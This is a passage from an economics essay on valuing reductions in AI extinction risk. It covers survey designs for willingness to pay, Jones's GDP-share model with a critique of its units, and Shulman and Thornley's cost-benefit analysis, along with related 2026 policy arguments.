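It is also unclear which losses people have in mind when they think about extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Stefan Schubert explains in the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that Parfit thought going from 99% to 100% was worse than going from peace to 99%, because it ends humanity's future, but predicted that most people would disagree.

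In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim about public opinion on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that he was right. People thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More people found it uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future.

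If a survey's scenario describes only the deaths, most respondents will probably not consider future generations. If it adds a paragraph about the centuries of human life that extinction would prevent, the amount they say they would pay may rise a lot. Neither version is obviously biased, since the paragraph would be true and relevant. The best solution is to show the paragraph to a random half of the sample and report both results.

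Later research gives no dollar amount either. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought preventing extinction deserved greatly increased resources. The American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

### What a direct survey could ask

A direct survey could use a referendum on a specific programme. Suppose Congress is considering an office that would test the most powerful AI systems and block the release of dangerous ones. The interviewer explains that, without the office, the chance that AI kills the respondent and most other people in the next ten years is 100 in 100,000. One group is told that the office would cut this chance to 99 in 100,000, and another is told 90 in 100,000. Each person then votes for or against the office, given the one-time federal tax they would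 have to pay for it. The tax varies at random between people, from perhaps $20 to several thousand dollars, and both groups face the same range of amounts.

The two cuts are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, self-interest alone predicts that people would pay about $100 for the first and $1,000 for the second. These are amounts per person, so a tax on households would have to allow for everyone in the home. The pattern of answers would help to explain them:

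| Mean WTP for the smaller cut | Mean WTP for the larger cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | People value the cut in their own risk at the usual rate |
| $500 | $5,000 | They also value other people's lives, or think the risk is higher than stated |
| $300 | $320 | They support AI safety in general and took little notice of the numbers |

Past surveys suggest that willingness to pay would rise too little with the size of the reduction in risk. If Americans responded to the AI programme as people did in the Hamilton survey, the group shown the larger reduction would offer to pay only about twice as much as the other group, and its implied VSL would be a fifth as high.

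Many respondents would also replace the stated risk with their own. Suppose someone privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and accepts, as in the first group, that the office would reduce the danger by a hundredth. They would then expect a cut of 50 in 100,000, which is 50 times the cut in the question. Self-interest would predict a payment of about $5,000, and an analyst who divided that by the stated cut would get a VSL of $500 million. The survey should ask people afterwards what risk they had in mind. Their answers would help to interpret the votes but would not fully correct them, because people who fear AI may both believe in a higher risk and be more willing to pay for any programme against it.

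Other respondents would reject the scenario. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Such people would vote no at any price. Researchers sometimes remove protest answers, but these votes would reflect a sincere view about the facts, and removing them would raise the average willingness to pay. Keeping them would mix how much people value safety with what they believe about AI. A careful study would report the average with and without them.

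Respondents would find the programme itself hard to believe in. People can easily picture a ship escorting a tanker, but it is much less clear how a testing office would stop an AI catastrophe, or how anyone could know that it cuts the risk by 10 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Respondents may also think that the danger will come from another country's AI whatever Congress does. The interviewer could describe an international agreement instead, but people might then vote on whether they like international agreements rather than on what reducing the risk is worth to them.

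Explaining all this would take time, because the subject is unfamiliar. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, only 24% of Americans surveyed included AI when they listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. A survey on AI might need even more explanation than the Alaska survey, and it would also have to describe pandemics and nuclear war to limit the embedding effect.

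The hardest thing to establish is whose lives respondents are valuing. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would prevent about 3,400 deaths in the United States on average, and about 80,000 worldwide. Some respondents will think only of their family, and others of everyone alive or of people not yet born. Georgarakos and colleagues were able to separate self-interest from concern for others by describing a programme that left the respondent out, but no believable programme could protect everyone except the respondent from extinction. A survey could instead compare what people would pay to prevent a catastrophe confined to the United States with what they would pay to prevent a global one, and make the same comparison between catastrophes that humanity would and would not recover from. The differences would show roughly how much people care about foreigners and future generations,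 but the government would still have to decide whether to count them.

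## Estimates calculated from the value of small risks of death

Governments can estimate the value of reducing AI risk without surveying people about AI. They already use a value of a statistical life (VSL) for road safety and pollution, and an analyst can multiply it by a policy's expected reduction in the risk of death from AI. The VSL should reflect the incomes of the people at risk, because richer people pay more for safety. The analyst also needs to estimate how much the policy reduces risk per dollar, since spending on AI safety may achieve little.

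This method doesn't require a survey about AI, but it can still rely on surveys about other risks. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wage studies, which measure how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to use stated-preference surveys. A European VSL may therefore depend on the size of the risk reduction used in the survey. Wage studies are based on real behaviour, but both methods usually deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of an AI catastrophe could be far larger.

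### Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average annual US output per head of about $85,000.

Simple multiplication stops working for risks this large, because income limits what people can pay. The same calculation for a 10% risk gives $1 million, which most people don't have. Spreading the payment over time helps a little, since $100,000 over 20 years is about 6% of GDP per person each year.

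Jones's model deals with the problem by making people pay out of their income. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, and each dollar given up hurts more than the one before. After giving up half their income, people in the model value the next dollar four times as highly as at the start, so the dollar value of their lives falls to a quarter. The best share of GDP to spend is approximately

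s ≈ φδ₀βV ÷ [u′(y)y] − 1 ÷ (ξTy),

where

- s is the share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives;
- δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (1%);
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove (one half);
- V is the value of the rest of a person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future;
- y is income, which Jones sets to 1, and u′(y) is the value of one more unit of it;
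- ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove (one half);
- T is the number of years until the danger arrives (10).

The first term is willingness to pay (WTP) to remove all the removable risk. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million, and the 30 years left after the danger has passed are worth $7.5 million. After discounting, those 30 years are worth about 120 times a year's consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 60% of a year's GDP. The second term allows for how well the spending works and is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 20%. Subtracting it leaves 40% of GDP.

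The approximation is accurate only when spending is small. The exact answer is 15.8%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, WTP halves to 30% and the approximation gives 10%, close to the exact 8.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the VSL, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In his formula, the best amount is zero when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1. This product is 3 in the baseline, but it falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%.

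### A problem with the units

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline described in his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 a person, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At a VSL of $10 million, that cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 a person, less than a third of the cost. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or more than one and a half years' GDP.

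The formula appears to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year in the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4%. It would also be zero in most of the simulations. At an initial risk of 5%, however, the corrected share is about 8% of GDP a year. The model can still justify very large spending, but only if the risk is higher than 1% or spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

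### The comparison with Covid

Jones also makes a comparison with the Covid pandemic that does not depend on the model. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a 2025 meeting, adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that the deaths and the costs were much clearer for Covid than for AI. People who stayed at home also protected themselves, whereas nobody can lower their own risk from AI by paying individually. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it, and its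 dangers are more predictable than those of AI.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a package of measures that would reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI is worth its cost. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

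They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
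4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the reduction in risk is safe here because the reduction is small. The benefit before discounting is about $3,850 per person, which most Americans could pay over a decade. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to future people are excluded.

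The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment. They imagine the many ways the world might turn out and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, but the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true figure were below about 0.06.

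The evidence is better for pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

AI has no such record, but its part of the package is cheap, at up to $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, that money would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. Jones's baseline implies that the first $10 billion would achieve less than a tenth of that reduction. Whether the true effect is closer to the break-even figure or to Jones's depends on whether cheap, useful safety work remains to be done. Shulman and Thornley think it does, because the world has spent so little on AI safety, less than $100 million a year by their estimate.

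Shulman and Thornley give future generations a separate and smaller role. A government that put overwhelming weight on future people would impose costs that voters would reject, so they want governments to count only what citizens would willingly pay on future people's behalf. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. The $5 is an illustration, and researchers would need a stated-preference survey to measure the real figure.

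Some economists would leave such altruism out of cost-benefit analysis because people who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs to them, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people will not have to pay for the refuges.

### Giving up most of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much higher figure. In their model, a planner acting for all of humanity would give up about 70% or more of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance that advanced AI kills everyone immediately.

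They assume that the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, in which case their equations reduce to

share given up = 1 − e^(−p(v + g/ρ)).

Here p is the risk, g is economic growth with AI, ρ is the planner's discount rate, and v is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, g/ρ is 10. Their results imply that v is about 10.8, so the planner gives up 1 − e^(−2.08), or 87.5%.

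This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. People would then be back at today's living standards and would be far richer afterwards. With growth and discounting both at 5%, the share sacrificed is still 69%, but recovery takes more than 23 years.

The result depends on the value assigned to a year of life. Jones's earlier work valued it at 6 years of consumption, which would lower the 69% to about 50%. Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions are cautious. If people are more averse to risk, the planner gives up almost everything or refuses to build the AI. But in their model the payment is certain to remove the whole risk, so their percentages are the most that complete safety could be worth and can't be read as a budget for research that might fail.

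### How far the risk estimates can be trusted

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that framing and overconfidence could distort such answers, and quotes a critic who says that people already worried about existential risk funded and worded the survey. Jones uses 1% partly to answer such doubts. But once the cost covers all ten years, his baseline supports some spending at a 5% risk and none at 1%.

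One possible response, which Lashkari raises, is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This rule favours spending if the main doubt is about the size of the risk, but it may favour keeping the money if the main doubt is whether spending works.

### Everyone dying at once

A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects their family and country to survive if they die, so a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from wage studies may be too low to apply to extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for the disagreement, which is that a population can replace the members it loses only if others survive.

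The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, and Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. It is unclear how much to add for extinction, especially since most people in Schubert and colleagues' survey did not judge it uniquely bad. A VSL also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as a permanent concentration of political power.

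### Future people and longer lives

Jones's main estimate ignores future people. When he includes one future generation the same size as the present one, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. With the cost corrected, the best share rises from zero to about 2.5%.

Advanced AI could also save lives, which counts against measures that delay it. *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

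| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Rich people gain little from more consumption but still gain a lot from more years of life. Suppose AI would immediately cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in the last column. Delaying it by a year would then raise each person's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, so the delay would save lives on net among people alive today only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than that. The assumption favors AI, since cures would take time to develop and reach patients.

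Lashkari notes that studies of how the VSL rises with income imply risk aversion of only 0.3 to 0.8, which would make even larger gambles acceptable. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because at 1 or below, a large enough increase in consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the largest acceptable risk of AI catastrophe, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With risk aversion of 2 and an AI that makes consumption unlimited, a lower discount rate cuts the largest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

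Jones's spending estimate leaves out these benefits because it assumes that AI will arrive on schedule no matter how much governments spend. This assumption is reasonable for research grants but not for a pause. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

### Public arguments in 2026

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. He also said that companies won't slow down by themselves because each believes that the others will carry on regardless, and that it may be safer than its competitors.

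The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh used Jones's figures as part of a broader case in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He argued that the people with the most to lose from extinction are mostly not yet born, so they can't vote or pay for protection, and that each country can hope others will bear the cost. He also questioned ordinary discounting, since at 5% a year one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years. These are good reasons to expect too little spending on safety, but they don't show how much spending would be enough.

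Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, makes the more practical proposal that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers could not price extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim, but they could estimate the losses from disasters that most people would survive. A calculation based only on deaths leaves those losses out.
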